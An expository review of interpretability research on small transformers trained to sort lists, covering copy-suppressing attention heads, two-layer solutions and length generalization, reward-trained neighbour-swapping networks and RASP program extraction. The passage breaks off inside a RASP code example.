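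The average and variance of the gaps don't determine the outcome on their own. Filtered lists of ten numbers with an average gap of 2.4 and a variance of 2.7 led to copy suppression, while random lists of 22 numbers with nearly the same values led to separate ranges. As the random lists got shorter, the outcome also changed from one working head to separate ranges, with no copy suppression in between. So the length of the lists or the exact distribution of the gaps must also matter.

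### What the suppressing head contributes

The suppressing head works against the right answer. To test what it contributes, the researchers ablated each head in turn in the network trained on small gaps, replacing the head's output with its average over the dataset. Without the copying head, the network performed much worse. Without the suppressing head, its accuracy did not change, but its loss rose slightly and it spread probability more evenly over the possible answers.

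The suppressing head therefore makes the network slightly more confident, which lowers the loss when the network is already right. This is surprising, because subtraction alone should make the network less confident. Suppose the copying head adds 9 to the logit of the right number and 1 to the logit of a wrong number. If the suppressing head divided its attention in the same way, it might subtract 1.8 and 0.2, and the right number's lead would shrink from 8 to 6.4.

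Some other effect must outweigh this. The suppressing head may attend relatively more to the rivals, or the entries beside its OV diagonal may raise the right logit. Layer normalisation may also contribute, since it rescales the combined output of the heads. The ablation doesn't separate these possibilities.

In GPT-2, by contrast, copy suppression seems to reduce the model's overconfidence by spreading its predictions more evenly. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines a head in the smallest version of the model. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because the word is already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The paper attributes at least 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions to this mechanism.

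*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* proposes that suppressing heads adjust confidence in whichever direction lowers the loss. GPT-2 is often wrong, so it benefits from less confidence, while the sorting network is always right and benefits from more. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only one head in each of two very different networks. McDougall and colleagues also caution that the effect on confidence in GPT-2 may be a side effect rather than the reason such heads form.

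The two suppressing heads also differ in what they can respond to, though both have negative OV diagonals. The GPT-2 head is in a later layer than the copying heads, so it can respond to what they predict. Ablating the copying heads therefore weakens the suppression too, which partly repairs the damage. In the sorting network, the copying and suppressing heads are in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output. The suppressing head would subtract the same amounts even if the copying head made a mistake or were removed.

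### Does training favour simpler solutions?

The researchers see vocabulary splitting as an example of a natural tendency towards simpler solutions. The LLC falls as the heads divide the numbers between them, even without weight decay. In the run without weight decay, the LLC dropped sharply between about step 2,000 and step 10,000, even though the circuit rank stayed constant. The division was less clean than with weight decay and was clearest for numbers below 20. This network had the lowest loss of any in the study.

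A run without layer normalisation shows why the researchers trust the LLC more than the circuit rank. The rank fell steeply within the first few hundred steps, as the tables became simple but useless. The network then got only about 20% of its predictions right, roughly what a network without attention can achieve. The LLC fell much later, when the heads divided the numbers and the network learned to sort most lists.

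Other pressures towards simplicity remain when weight decay is removed, though. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* notes that Adam, the method that updates the weights, also has a regularising effect. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each update over to the next) lowered the LLC of an image classifier. The run without weight decay is evidence that the division doesn't require weight decay, but it doesn't show what networks do without any pressure towards simplicity.

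A more basic problem is that the loss falls while the heads divide the numbers among themselves. Training is designed to lower the loss, so it would favour this split even if simplicity played no part. Showing that training favours simple solutions would require a case where it reaches the simpler of two solutions with the same loss.

It is also unclear whether the division causes the fall in the LLC. The one-head network has no second head to share the numbers with, yet its LLC also falls a little around step 1,000. At that point, regular stripes form beside the diagonal of its OV table. The researchers suspect these stripes are simpler than the earlier irregular pattern, because the same rule then applies to every number. In the earlier report, they say they have no conclusive evidence that the division explains the drop in the two-head network.

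When the researchers randomly swapped some neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists, the two heads did not divide the numbers between them and the LLC did not fall. This suggests that the division and the fall are linked, but the swaps also changed the QK tables in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division. The LLC also doesn't fall in every transformer. In one that computes running totals, it rose and then levelled off, and the circuits went straight to their final form.

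The network that developed copy suppression had the lowest LLC in the main comparison, and so the simplest solution by that measure, but it did considerably worse than the baseline on unfamiliar gaps. Its solution may be simple because it is specialised for lists with small gaps.

The researchers warn against generalising from such a small network. They trained the baseline with three seeds, and the number of ranges varied by up to one. They don't expect other seeds to change the main findings, but they did not check this systematically.

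Related work has found similar stages in other transformers. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in structure and behaviour in a language model and in a transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. It calls the evidence for a deeper link "suggestive". In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) calculate a separate LLC for each part of a network and use it to follow how the heads of a two-layer language model specialise. The same method could help show whether each head in the sorting network becomes simpler as its ranges separate, or whether most of the drop in the LLC comes from the stripes that also form in a single head.

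## Two-layer transformers: two ways to sort and to find a minimum

One attention head is enough to sort a list of distinct numbers, so a two-layer transformer has one more layer than it needs. Gatmiry and colleagues trained many two-layer transformers to see what the extra layer does after training. Their networks learn to sort 16 distinct numbers between 1 and 256, and each layer has one attention head followed by an MLP.

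The networks have no positional encoding, the extra input that marks each token's place in the sequence. In early trials, positional encodings led to algorithms that were harder to interpret. They also give a network unfamiliar values when a list is longer than those in training. Leaving them out let the researchers study length generalization, which here means sorting lists of other lengths after training only on lists of length 16. They tested every length from 2 to 256, where the list contains the whole vocabulary.

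### Two solutions to the same task

Gatmiry and colleagues call a network a single-stage solution if it still sorts every list without its second attention layer, and a two-stage solution if it fails on almost every list without that layer. Every network fit one of these two definitions, and all of them needed their first attention layer. Removing the second attention layer leaves the second layer's MLP in place, so a single-stage network may still use part of its second layer.

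The two-stage networks stay almost perfect on longer lists, up to 256 numbers, while the single-stage networks get worse. The more complex solution generalizes better here, although many researchers expect simpler solutions to do so.

Like the head in a one-layer sorting transformer, the head of a single-stage network usually attends most strongly to the next number but also gives some attention to larger ones. Sometimes a larger number gets the most attention, but the network still outputs the correct number. The researchers hypothesize that the head only selects a few candidates, and the MLPs and unembedding matrix then pick the right one. McDougall's one-layer network has no MLP and corrects similar mistakes through its OV circuit.

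### Why longer lists are harder

The vocabulary stays fixed while the lists get longer, so the numbers in a list are closer together. For random lists of $K$ different numbers between 1 and 256, the average gap is $257/(K+1)$, and a gap is exactly 1 with probability $K/256$.

| Length of the list | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
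| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

In training, a list of 16 numbers contains about one gap of 1 on average, but lists with many small gaps side by side almost never appear. Single-stage networks fail on shuffled runs of consecutive numbers even when the list is short, and every list of length 256 is such a run.

To measure this weakness, the researchers placed runs of consecutive numbers in otherwise random lists and scored only the predictions inside the runs. Two-stage networks trained on lists of at least 12 numbers made no mistakes, however long the run. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of the predictions right when the whole list was one run. Sorting such a list takes 31 of these predictions, so if mistakes were independent, only about 3% of the lists would be sorted correctly. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers, which contain small gaps far more often,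 had no trouble with runs.

Longer training lists create a different weakness, because they contain fewer large gaps. Every network handles gaps up to a certain size and fails abruptly beyond it, and this limit is lower when the average gap in training is smaller. Two-stage networks can usually handle larger gaps than single-stage networks trained on lists of the same length.

### Dividing the work by gap size

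One of Gatmiry and colleagues' two hypotheses about why two-stage networks perform better is that the attention layers divide the work by gap size, with the first handling small gaps and the second handling larger ones. In a single-stage network, one head has to find the next number whether it is 1 away or 50 away. If another layer handles the large gaps, that head may learn to separate close numbers more sharply. The heads in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* also specialize, but by ranges of numbers and within a single layer.

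The attention weights fit this hypothesis. As the gap grows, the first layer of a two-stage network attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and the numbers the network has already written, none of which can be the next number.

Similarly, with the second attention layer ablated, most two-stage networks still predict the next number perfectly when it is only 1 larger than the current one. A minority fail even then, so two-stage networks differ in how much of the task their first layer does.

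In 23 two-stage networks that sort 32 numbers between 1 and 512, the researchers also forced each layer to attend to a wrong number and counted how often the network then wrote that number. For the first layer, they changed only the path that bypasses the second attention layer.

At a gap of 1, the success rates varied widely between networks. In about 20% of cases, either intervention alone could change the answer. At a gap of 10, the first layer's direct path had much less influence, and at 20 it had almost none. Forcing the second layer still worked nearly every time.

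In a further test without the second attention layer, accuracy at a gap of 1 also depended on the current number. It was near chance for small numbers, rose steeply around 150 and was almost perfect above 250. At a gap of 10, it levelled off at about 70%, and at a gap of 50 it stayed near zero throughout. A division of work between the layers based only on gap size doesn't explain why the first layer relies more on the second for small numbers.

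These tests show which layer controls the answer, but not that the division between layers causes length generalization. The best evidence for that link comes from networks trained on lists of only four numbers, whose performance on longer lists varies a lot. Among the two-stage networks in this group, greater first-layer attention to the unsorted list at a gap of 1 was correlated with better performance on lists of 256 numbers (correlation 0.77).

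Training on longer lists removed this variation. Every two-stage network trained on lists of at least 16 numbers generalized almost perfectly to lists of 256, while none trained on shorter lists generalized perfectly. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) derives theoretical minimum training lengths for some one- and two-layer transformers, and these minimums grow with the size of the vocabulary and of the weights.

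### How the first layer can narrow the search

Both layers contribute when gaps are of ordinary size. In two-stage networks, the first layer gives most attention to the correct next number about 86% of the time, compared with about 99.5% for the second. Gatmiry and colleagues' other hypothesis is that the second layer does better because the first passes it an upper bound on the answer.

Suppose the network has just written 250, and the next numbers in sorted order are 258, 263 and 290. If the first layer attends mostly to 263, it has picked the wrong number, but the second layer can now search only the numbers from 250 to 263 and find 258. Its scores only need to rank the numbers correctly within this window, rather than across all the numbers above 250. The researchers call this property windowed monotonicity.

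They looked for this effect in the scores of the second attention layer. These scores depended mainly on what the first layer attended to at the current position, and little on what it attended to at the position of the number being scored. When the first layer attended to some number $x$ at the current position, the second layer gave high scores to numbers between the current one and $x$.

An intervention supports this reading. With 250 as the current number, the researchers forced the first layer to attend to different targets and recorded which numbers the second layer then attended to. When they averaged the second layer's attention over 23 networks, the number with the most attention usually lay between 250 and the target. It rose with the target but levelled off at about 300, however far away the target was.

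In a trained network, the first layer usually spreads its attention over several numbers. The researchers therefore also split the forced attention equally between two, three or four targets. The second layer's choice followed the smallest target rather than the average of the targets. This helps with sorting because the smallest candidate is the most likely to come next.

The first layer's MLP seems to pass the upper bound to the second attention layer. In 13 of 15 two-stage networks, accuracy fell by at most 0.05 percentage points when the second attention layer received only this MLP's output, without the original embedding or the first head's output. The other two networks, both with a vocabulary of 1,024 numbers, used additional information.

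The pattern does not hold when the first layer's target is very close to the current number. Close targets are typical of the longest lists, so an upper bound may help on lists of moderate length but can't explain why two-stage networks still work when nearly every gap is 1. For those lists, the main explanation has to be the division by gap size. Gatmiry and colleagues did not block the upper bound and then test the networks on longer lists, so its contribution to length generalization is still a hypothesis.

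Both hypotheses predict more focused attention, which the researchers measured by counting the numbers that each receive more than 4% of the attention. At the training length, this count is about 1.5 for either layer of a two-stage network and 3.6 for the first layer of a single-stage network. On lists eight times as long, the first layer's count is 3.1 in two-stage networks and 8.7 in single-stage ones. The second layer of a two-stage network loses focus faster, and its count reaches about 6 at 16 times the training length.

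Veličković and colleagues proved that softmax attention must spread out as lists grow, and their proof also applies to two-stage networks. In these networks, attention only has to stay concentrated enough for lists of up to 256 numbers, because a longer list would contain repeats.

### What decides which solution training finds

The starting weights largely determine which solution a network learns. Gatmiry and colleagues could control the outcome by changing the scale of these weights, which is the standard deviation of a layer's random starting values. For each setting, they trained 100 networks on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 128.

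| Scale in the first layer | Scale in the second layer | Two-stage solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

The researchers think a plausible explanation is that a layer with larger starting weights also receives larger updates at first, so it learns sooner. If the first layer learns faster, it may solve the task before the second attention layer learns anything useful. This fits the finding that, in single-stage networks, the second attention layer almost never attends to the number the network is about to write.

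Networks steered in this way mostly generalize like others of their type. Making the second layer's scale too large has a small drawback, though, because some of the resulting two-stage networks do worse on long lists. The worst of them depended more on its second layer than the best one did and seemed to divide the work less by gap size.

Changing both scales together has a less regular effect. The two solutions are about equally common when the starting weights are very small, and nearly all networks are single-stage when they are very large. At intermediate scales, the more common solution changes from one scale to the next.

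Harder tasks also make two-stage networks more common. With numbers up to 64, nearly all networks are single-stage, while with numbers up to 512, most are two-stage. A larger vocabulary probably makes neighbouring numbers harder for a single head to tell apart. Two-stage networks become less common when each number is represented by a longer vector. For a vocabulary of 256, all networks are two-stage at 32 entries per vector and none are at 80. The two types are equally common at about 61 entries.

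These results suggest that networks learn to use the second attention layer when the task is hard for their size. The length of the training lists fits this pattern less well, since the share of two-stage networks goes up and down as the lists get longer. Gatmiry and colleagues don't explain why.

### More layers and more heads

Transformers with four layers and one head per layer show the same sensitivity to their starting weights. Among 50 such networks with equal scales in every layer, some needed two attention layers to sort, some three and some all four. None could sort with only the first layer, although one layer is enough. When the researchers halved the scale of the later layers, 14 of the 50 networks needed only the first layer.

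Those 14 networks failed on longer lists, while every network that needed more than one layer succeeded. The explanation for two-layer networks does not easily extend to deeper ones. A brief look at those revealed no clean division by gap size and no steady narrowing of the search from layer to layer. Either deeper networks generalize for other reasons, or the two proposed mechanisms are not essential even in two-layer networks.

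Adding heads within a layer has a larger effect. With two heads per layer, single-stage networks also generalize to longer lists, and so do one-layer transformers. The weakness of single-stage solutions therefore comes from relying on one head, and adding a second attention layer is only one way to avoid it.

This fits the idea that specialization helps, since two heads in one layer could also divide the gaps or the numbers between them, although Gatmiry and colleagues did not determine whether they do. They found that trained networks use spare heads more consistently than spare layers. In all 20 of their one-layer, two-head networks, removing either head eliminated most of the accuracy, even though one head of that size could have sorted the lists alone. Removable heads were more common in networks with four or eight heads per layer.

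### Finding the minimum

The same two-layer design can also learn to find the smallest number in a list, but for this task the single-stage networks generalized better to longer lists, the reverse of the pattern for sorting. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the networks on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. They needed this larger vocabulary because two-stage solutions were rare with smaller ones. They also chose a scale for the starting weights at which both solutions appeared about equally often.

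Both types are highly accurate on lists of 16, but they have different weaknesses. Two lists with a minimum of 100 illustrate them.

| Kind of list | Example | More reliable solution |
|---|---|---|
| Many numbers close to the minimum | 100, 102, 103, 105, 107, 108 | Single-stage |
| Repeated numbers | 100, 180, 180, 180, 180, 180 | Two-stage |

Both difficulties are more common in longer lists, but crowding becomes the bigger problem. A random list of 16 numbers has on average only 0.2 other numbers within 50 of its minimum, while a list of 256 has about three. The chance that the second-smallest number occurs more than once rises only from about 0.2% to 3%. Crowded lists, on which the two-stage networks do badly, become typical as length increases.

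Repeats make the minimum difficult to find because it needs a larger lead in attention score over a number that appears many times. The same is true of the maximum in the network that picks the largest number. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a second layer may help produce this lead. They have not worked out how the two-stage networks find the minimum or why these networks fail on crowded lists.

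In sorting, the two-stage networks are the ones that handle crowded lists well. A second attention layer can therefore help or hurt length generalization, depending on whether the lists on which a solution fails become more common as lists get longer.

A third task gave a less clear result. The network receives a set of coin values and an amount, and it repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that still fits. With coins of 1, 4 and 9 and an amount of 12, it should write the remainders 3, 2, 1 and 0. This greedy rule uses four coins, although three coins of 4 would be enough. Each step resembles a sorting step in reverse, since the network has to find the next value at or below the current one.

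The researchers trained networks on sets of eight coin values and tested them on larger sets. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to generalize better, but the link was weaker. The networks also didn't fall into two separate groups, since many lost only part of their accuracy without the second layer.

### Earlier studies of sorting with several layers

Researchers had noticed the trouble with close numbers and the trouble with long lists well before they connected the two. In *Neural Execution Engines* (2020), Yan, Swersky and colleagues trained a much deeper transformer, with six layers to read the list and six to write the output, on lists of at most eight numbers, each between 0 and 255. Its accuracy fell below 10% on lists of 100 numbers.

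This transformer often confused close numbers, even at the training length. Given a shuffled list of the numbers from 237 to 244, it wrote 237, 238, 240, 244 and 243, then the end marker, and then 237 and 242. On longer lists, its attention blurred after the first few numbers, and it often wrote the same number repeatedly. Gatmiry and colleagues link the two problems by noting that longer lists contain more close numbers.

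Yan and colleagues solved the problem by hiding each number from the network's attention once the network had written it, so that at each step it only had to find the minimum of the remaining numbers. After training on lists of up to eight numbers, this version sorted lists of 100 without error. However, it needed training on the algorithm's individual steps and an additional component to update the record of hidden numbers, while the two-stage networks generalize without either.

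Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, studied a task for which one layer was not enough in practice. Each item has one of five shapes, one of five colours and one of five textures, and the network sorts by shape, then by colour, then by texture. They trained the networks on lists of 5 to 25 items and tested them on lists of 26 to 50. The networks they compared had about the same number of weights.

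| Network | Item accuracy on longer lists |
|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 76.5% |
| One layer, two heads | 91.0% |
| Two layers, one head each | 99.6% |

In the two-layer networks, the first layer mostly attended to unsorted items with the same shape as the current one, and the second attended almost entirely to the next item. This also seems to narrow the search, but the first layer selects a group of items instead of an upper bound. Increasing random labels marked the order of the items. With ordinary positional encodings, the same design reached only 57% or 73%, depending on the encoding.

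*Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (Awasthi and Gupta, 2023) contains the closest precedent for the two-stage solution. Its main networks have two layers with 16 heads each and no positional encoding, and are trained to sort numbers between 1 and 100, with repeats allowed. Awasthi and Gupta traced the computation by comparing the vectors inside the network with those that represent each number at its input and output.

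For the list 5, 17, 43, 78, 92, the vector at the separator points to the minimum, 5, after the first attention layer. Once the network has written 43, the vector at that position points to both 43 and 78 after the second attention layer. The last MLP then removes 43 and leaves 78, the correct next number. Gatmiry and colleagues note the resemblance to their own two-stage solution. But Awasthi and Gupta did not remove the second attention layer, so their analysis shows where the next number appears, not whether the network needs that layer to find it.

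A single layer without positional information can't sort lists with repeated numbers, but Awasthi and Gupta describe weights that would let two layers do it. The first layer marks each number in the unsorted list with +1 and each number already written to the output with −1. In the second layer, one head attends to all copies of the current number and averages their marks, while another finds the next larger number and gives it a small bonus.

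Suppose the network is sorting 5, 3, 5, 8 and has written 3 and 5. There are two unsorted 5s and one written 5, so the average mark is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or one third. If the bonus for 8 is only 0.1, the network writes another 5. The marks then average to zero, and the network writes 8.

This construction multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which keeps the attention focused. *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* proves a related result, that a transformer with fixed weights can approximately sort lists of any length. Neither proof shows that training will find such weights.

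In Awasthi and Gupta's experiments, networks given ordinary training on lists of up to 20 numbers failed on lists of 100, even with more data or up to 12 layers. The researchers then tried two remedies, the score multiplier from their construction and an additional training task in which the network gets a list and one of its numbers and has to give the next larger one. The table shows the share of lists that two-layer networks sorted completely after training on 160 million examples.

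| Training | Lists of 50 | Lists of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | 89% | 0% |
| With the score multiplier | 99.4% | 45.2% |
| With the additional task | 99.2% | 52.4% |
| With both | 99.7% | 64.8% |

Adding more training lists with repeats raised the score of networks also trained on the additional task to 92.6% on lists of 100, but networks trained only to sort stayed near zero. Training on another related task, finding the rarer of two numbers, made sorting worse, although sorting with repeats also depends on comparing how often numbers occur.

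It is unclear why these networks failed under ordinary training while Gatmiry and colleagues' two-stage networks generalized without help. Repeated numbers may be one reason, since a random list of 100 numbers between 1 and 100 contains only about 63 different ones. Short training lists are another possible reason. Four fifths of Awasthi and Gupta's training lists had only two to five numbers, and Gatmiry and colleagues also found worse generalization after training on very short lists. Nobody appears to have varied repetition and training length separately.

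## A transformer trained by reward to sort by swapping neighbours

The sorting transformers described so far were trained on lists paired with their sorted versions. Bhalla, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained small transformers to sort using rewards instead. The network receives a list in its current order and chooses two neighbouring entries to swap. It then receives the changed list and chooses again, until the list is in order. During training, it receives a reward for reaching a sorted list, but no examples of correct swaps.

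A swap is correct if the two neighbours are in the wrong order. In the list 2, 5, 1, 3, the only correct swap is 5 and 1. An inversion is any pair in the wrong order, whether or not the two are neighbours. This list has three inversions: 2 and 1, 5 and 1, and 5 and 3. A correct swap removes exactly one inversion, because it doesn't change the order of any other pair. Any series of correct swaps therefore sorts the list in the fewest possible steps, which is three here.

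Bubble sort is the textbook method based on such swaps. It goes through the list from left to right, compares each number with the next one and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It repeats this until a whole pass needs no swaps. Programmers rarely use it because it is slow on long lists.

### Learning from reward

The network gets a reward of 1 for the swap that completes the sorted list and −0.001 for every other swap. An attempt ends when the list is sorted or after 1,000 swaps. Training also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so sorting a list in five swaps is worth slightly more than sorting it in seven. But the reward doesn't favour one correct swap over another, because all of them leave the same number of inversions.

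The training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. One output of the network, the actor, gives each possible swap a probability. Another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. After a batch of attempts, PPO makes swaps more likely if they led to more reward than the critic had estimated, and less likely if they led to less. It also limits how much one update can change these probabilities, which keeps training stable.

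Bhalla and colleagues trained 475 networks on lists of the numbers 1 to 6 or 1 to 8, each for one to ten million swaps. Every network has one attention head followed by a linear layer, with no MLP. The embedding size, which is also the size of the queries and keys, ranges from 2 to 128. Each entry's embedding combines the number and its place in the list. The actor and the critic both use the output at the last position, the only one with access to the whole list.

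The researchers tested the networks on every possible order of the numbers, 720 for lists of six and 40,320 for lists of eight. Among networks with embedding sizes above 16, 99.2% of those for six numbers and 37.4% of those for eight chose a correct swap every time. The networks for eight numbers were either almost perfect or much worse. Training them for ten million swaps instead of two million raised their average accuracy from 74.3% to 90.7%.

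The longer lists are harder partly because the reward is rare at first. An untrained network chooses swaps roughly at random, and in 1,000 swaps it can reach at most 2.5% of the possible orders of eight numbers. Most early attempts therefore end without the reward for a sorted list.

### A ranking in the attention weights

In the networks that sort well, the attention weights at the last position tend to be larger for larger numbers, much as they are in a network that finds the maximum. Bhalla and colleagues propose that the rest of the network subtracts the weights of neighbouring entries from each other and swaps the pair whose weights drop the most from left to right.

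The architecture makes this rule easy to carry out. Write $e_x$ for the embedding of the number $x$ and $p_j$ for the embedding of place $j$. If the network adds the two, as GPT-style models usually do, and doesn't rescale the sum, the head's weighted average of the values is

$$\sum_j A_j W_V(e_{x_j}+p_j)=\sum_j A_j W_V e_{x_j}+\sum_j A_j W_V p_j.$$

With equal weights, this average would be the same for every list, because every list has the same numbers and the same places. If each number has its own fixed weight, the first sum is still the same for every list, but the second depends on how much attention each place receives. A linear layer can then calculate the difference in attention between each pair of neighbouring places and use it as the logit for that swap.

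Suppose the numbers 1 to 6 get the made-up weights 0.02, 0.06, 0.11, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.37. The rule then sorts the list 2, 5, 1, 3, 6, 4 as follows.

| Current list | Drops between neighbours | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 1, 3, 6, 4 | 5 to 1: 0.24; 6 to 4: 0.19 | 5 and 1 |
| 2, 1, 5, 3, 6, 4 | 2 to 1: 0.04; 5 to 3: 0.15; 6 to 4: 0.19 | 6 and 4 |
| 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, 6 | 2 to 1: 0.04; 5 to 3: 0.15 | 5 and 3 |
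| 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6 | 2 to 1: 0.04; 5 to 4: 0.08 | 5 and 4 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 to 1: 0.04 | 2 and 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | none | sorted |

The list has five inversions, and the rule removes them in five swaps. Bubble sort also needs five swaps, but makes them in a different order. After swapping 5 and 1, bubble sort moves to the next pair and swaps 5 and 3, while the rule swaps 6 and 4. The paper calls the mechanism a bubble sort circuit, although the two methods have in common only that they swap neighbours that are out of order.

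### How often the rule holds

The researchers measured the ranking by the share of pairs of entries whose attention weights are in the same order as their numbers. A random ranking would get 50% right on average. In networks with large embeddings, the average was 87% for lists of six, which leaves about two of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. For lists of eight, it was 78% among the accurate networks, although a figure caption in the paper gives it as above 80%, and 57% among the inaccurate ones.

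They also checked how often the chosen swap had the largest drop in attention, or one of the two largest. These figures need a baseline because half of all orders of six numbers have only one or two correct swaps, so any network that sorts well will often agree with the rule by chance. The table compares the accurate networks with a hypothetical one that picks at random among the correct swaps. This baseline assumes that the attention weights rank the numbers perfectly.

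| Chosen swap | Lists of six | Lists of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Has the largest drop, trained networks | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Has the largest drop, random correct swap | 45% | 31% |
| Has one of the two largest drops, trained networks | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| Has one of the two largest drops, random correct swap | 82% | 61% |

The networks' swaps match the largest drop well above the baseline rate, so the networks favour large drops. The 94% for lists of six is only 12 points above the 82% that random correct swaps would give.

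The rule still predicts the wrong swap about a quarter of the time. A random list of six numbers takes 7.5 swaps to sort on average. If the errors were independent, the rule would predict every swap for only about 13% of six-number lists. For lists of eight, which take 14 swaps on average, it would do so for about 2.5%.

The imperfect ranking also doesn't fit the networks' accuracy. Nearly all the networks for six numbers with embedding sizes above 16 make no mistakes on any list. But in the list 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, the only correct swap is 4 and 3. If a network gave 3 more attention than 4, there would be no drop between them, and the rule would miss the swap. Either the ranking errors in these networks cause no sorting mistakes, or the networks also use information that the rule leaves out.

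The paper also doesn't make fully clear whether the rule compares attention scores before or after softmax. Its formula for the attention weights omits softmax, but it describes the weights as values between 0 and 1. Softmax doesn't change the ranking, but it can change which drop is largest. Suppose the score before softmax rises by 1 whenever the number rises by 1. In the list 2, 5, 1, 3, 6, 4, the largest drop in these scores is from 5 to 1. After softmax, the weights are 0.233 for 5, 0.004 for 1, 0.634 for 6 and 0.086 for 4, so the largest drop is from 6 to 4. Both swaps are correct, so the network's accuracy doesn't show which version of the rule it follows.

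### What a larger embedding changes

With ten million training swaps on lists of length six, accuracy levels off near 100% at an embedding size of about 6. The quality of the ranking and the match between the chosen swap and the largest drop keep improving until an embedding size of about 30. Beyond that, larger embeddings make little difference.

The early levelling-off of accuracy is plausible because a list of six has five pairs of neighbours, so the head's output needs only about five entries to carry the differences between neighbours that the rule requires. This doesn't explain why the ranking improves up to 30. In short vectors, the information about numbers and places may overlap, so that the attention a number gets depends partly on its place. In plots of two accurate networks, the one with the best ranking gives each number much the same attention from list to list, while the other's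 attention varies far more and its ranking is worse.

The queries and keys grow with the embedding, so either the larger embedding or the larger queries and keys could be responsible for the cleaner ranking. Gatmiry and colleagues found that embedding size also affects which of two solutions a two-layer transformer learns when it trains on sorted lists.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that making a network wider than its task requires could be an easy way to make it more interpretable. The conference abstract of *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* likewise concludes that size improves interpretability. But the researchers measured only how well the networks fit this particular ranking and swap rule. A large network could follow a different rule just as cleanly and still score badly on both measures.

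Their explanation of how small networks fail is less convincing. They describe a "local greedy trap", in which a network swaps the most obviously wrong pair of neighbours when it should temporarily allow more local disorder to fix a larger problem. Sorting never requires passing up such a swap. The swap can leave more pairs of neighbours in the wrong order, as when 2, 4, 1, 3 becomes 2, 1, 4, 3, but it always removes an inversion, so a network that always swapped an obviously wrong pair would sort every list. The failing networks must sometimes swap neighbours that were already in the right order.

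### Whether the ranking is a world model

In artificial intelligence, a world model usually means an internal model that predicts how actions will change an environment, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The sorting study doesn't show that the networks predict how a swap will change the list. They don't need to, since they receive the new list before each choice. The critic's estimate of future reward comes closest to a prediction, but the researchers didn't analyze how the network computes it.

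Bhalla and colleagues use the term in a weaker sense, to mean a representation of the essential features of the environment's current state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose tests for such a representation. They look for a simple function, such as a weighted sum, that recovers the state from the network's internal values. They then check whether the result is trivial and whether the network uses it.

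The representation is trivial by their standard if an equally simple function of the input also gives it. This is a problem for the sorting networks because the input already contains the whole state. If each token is a column with a single 1, a fixed weighted sum gives the number at every place, and therefore the ranking. The networks did have to learn the order of the tokens, and their only clue to it was which swaps eventually led to reward.

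Li and colleagues also exclude representations that the task more or less forces on the network. To reach perfect accuracy, a network must distinguish the right order from the wrong one for every pair of numbers. For example, the only correct swap in the list 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, 6 is 5 and 3. But a network could learn the 15 pairs of six numbers as separate facts. Placing all the numbers on one scale is a more compact solution, and evidence of such a scale is the study's most interesting result.

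The evidence that the networks use this scale is only correlational. The researchers compared attention weights with choices, but didn't change the weights to see whether the choices changed. A simple test would be to exchange the attention weights of 4 and 5 in the list 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6. The largest drop would then be between these two, and a network that follows the rule should swap them, even though they are in the right order.

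*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes similar interventions on a transformer that solves 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cubes. The researchers read the state of the cube from the network's internal values and tested whether changing those values could steer the network. Explicitly training the network to represent the cube made it easier to steer and improved its planning after reinforcement learning.

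It is also unknown how well the rule would predict a sorting network's choices on new lists. The researchers scored the networks on every possible order and held none out of training. Over a million training swaps, a network for six numbers makes an average of about 1,400 choices for each of the 720 orders. Applying the rule also requires first running the network on the list to get its attention weights. A stricter test would hold some orders out of training, give each number one fixed weight based on the other orders, and use those weights to predict the swaps on the held-out orders.

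## Extracting readable programs from trained networks

In the cases so far, researchers worked out each algorithm by hand from weights and attention patterns, which is slow even for a network with one attention head. Several groups have tried to replace this work with a procedure that outputs a program a person can read, run and check.

### RASP and its sorting program

A program extracted from a transformer has to be written in a language that suits transformers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program starts with the input tokens and their positions, numbered from 0, and combines them with a few operations.

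| Operation | What it does | Counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | Compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition | Attention pattern |
| `aggregate` | Averages the values at the marked positions | Weighted average of the values |
| `selector_width` | Counts the marked positions | Attention followed by an MLP |
| Arithmetic | Changes the value at each position separately | MLP |

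To sort a list, a RASP program counts how many numbers are smaller than each number, which gives its rank, and then moves each number to the position that equals its rank:

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank    = selector_width(smaller)
match   = select(rank, indices, ==)
sorted  = aggregate(match, tokens)
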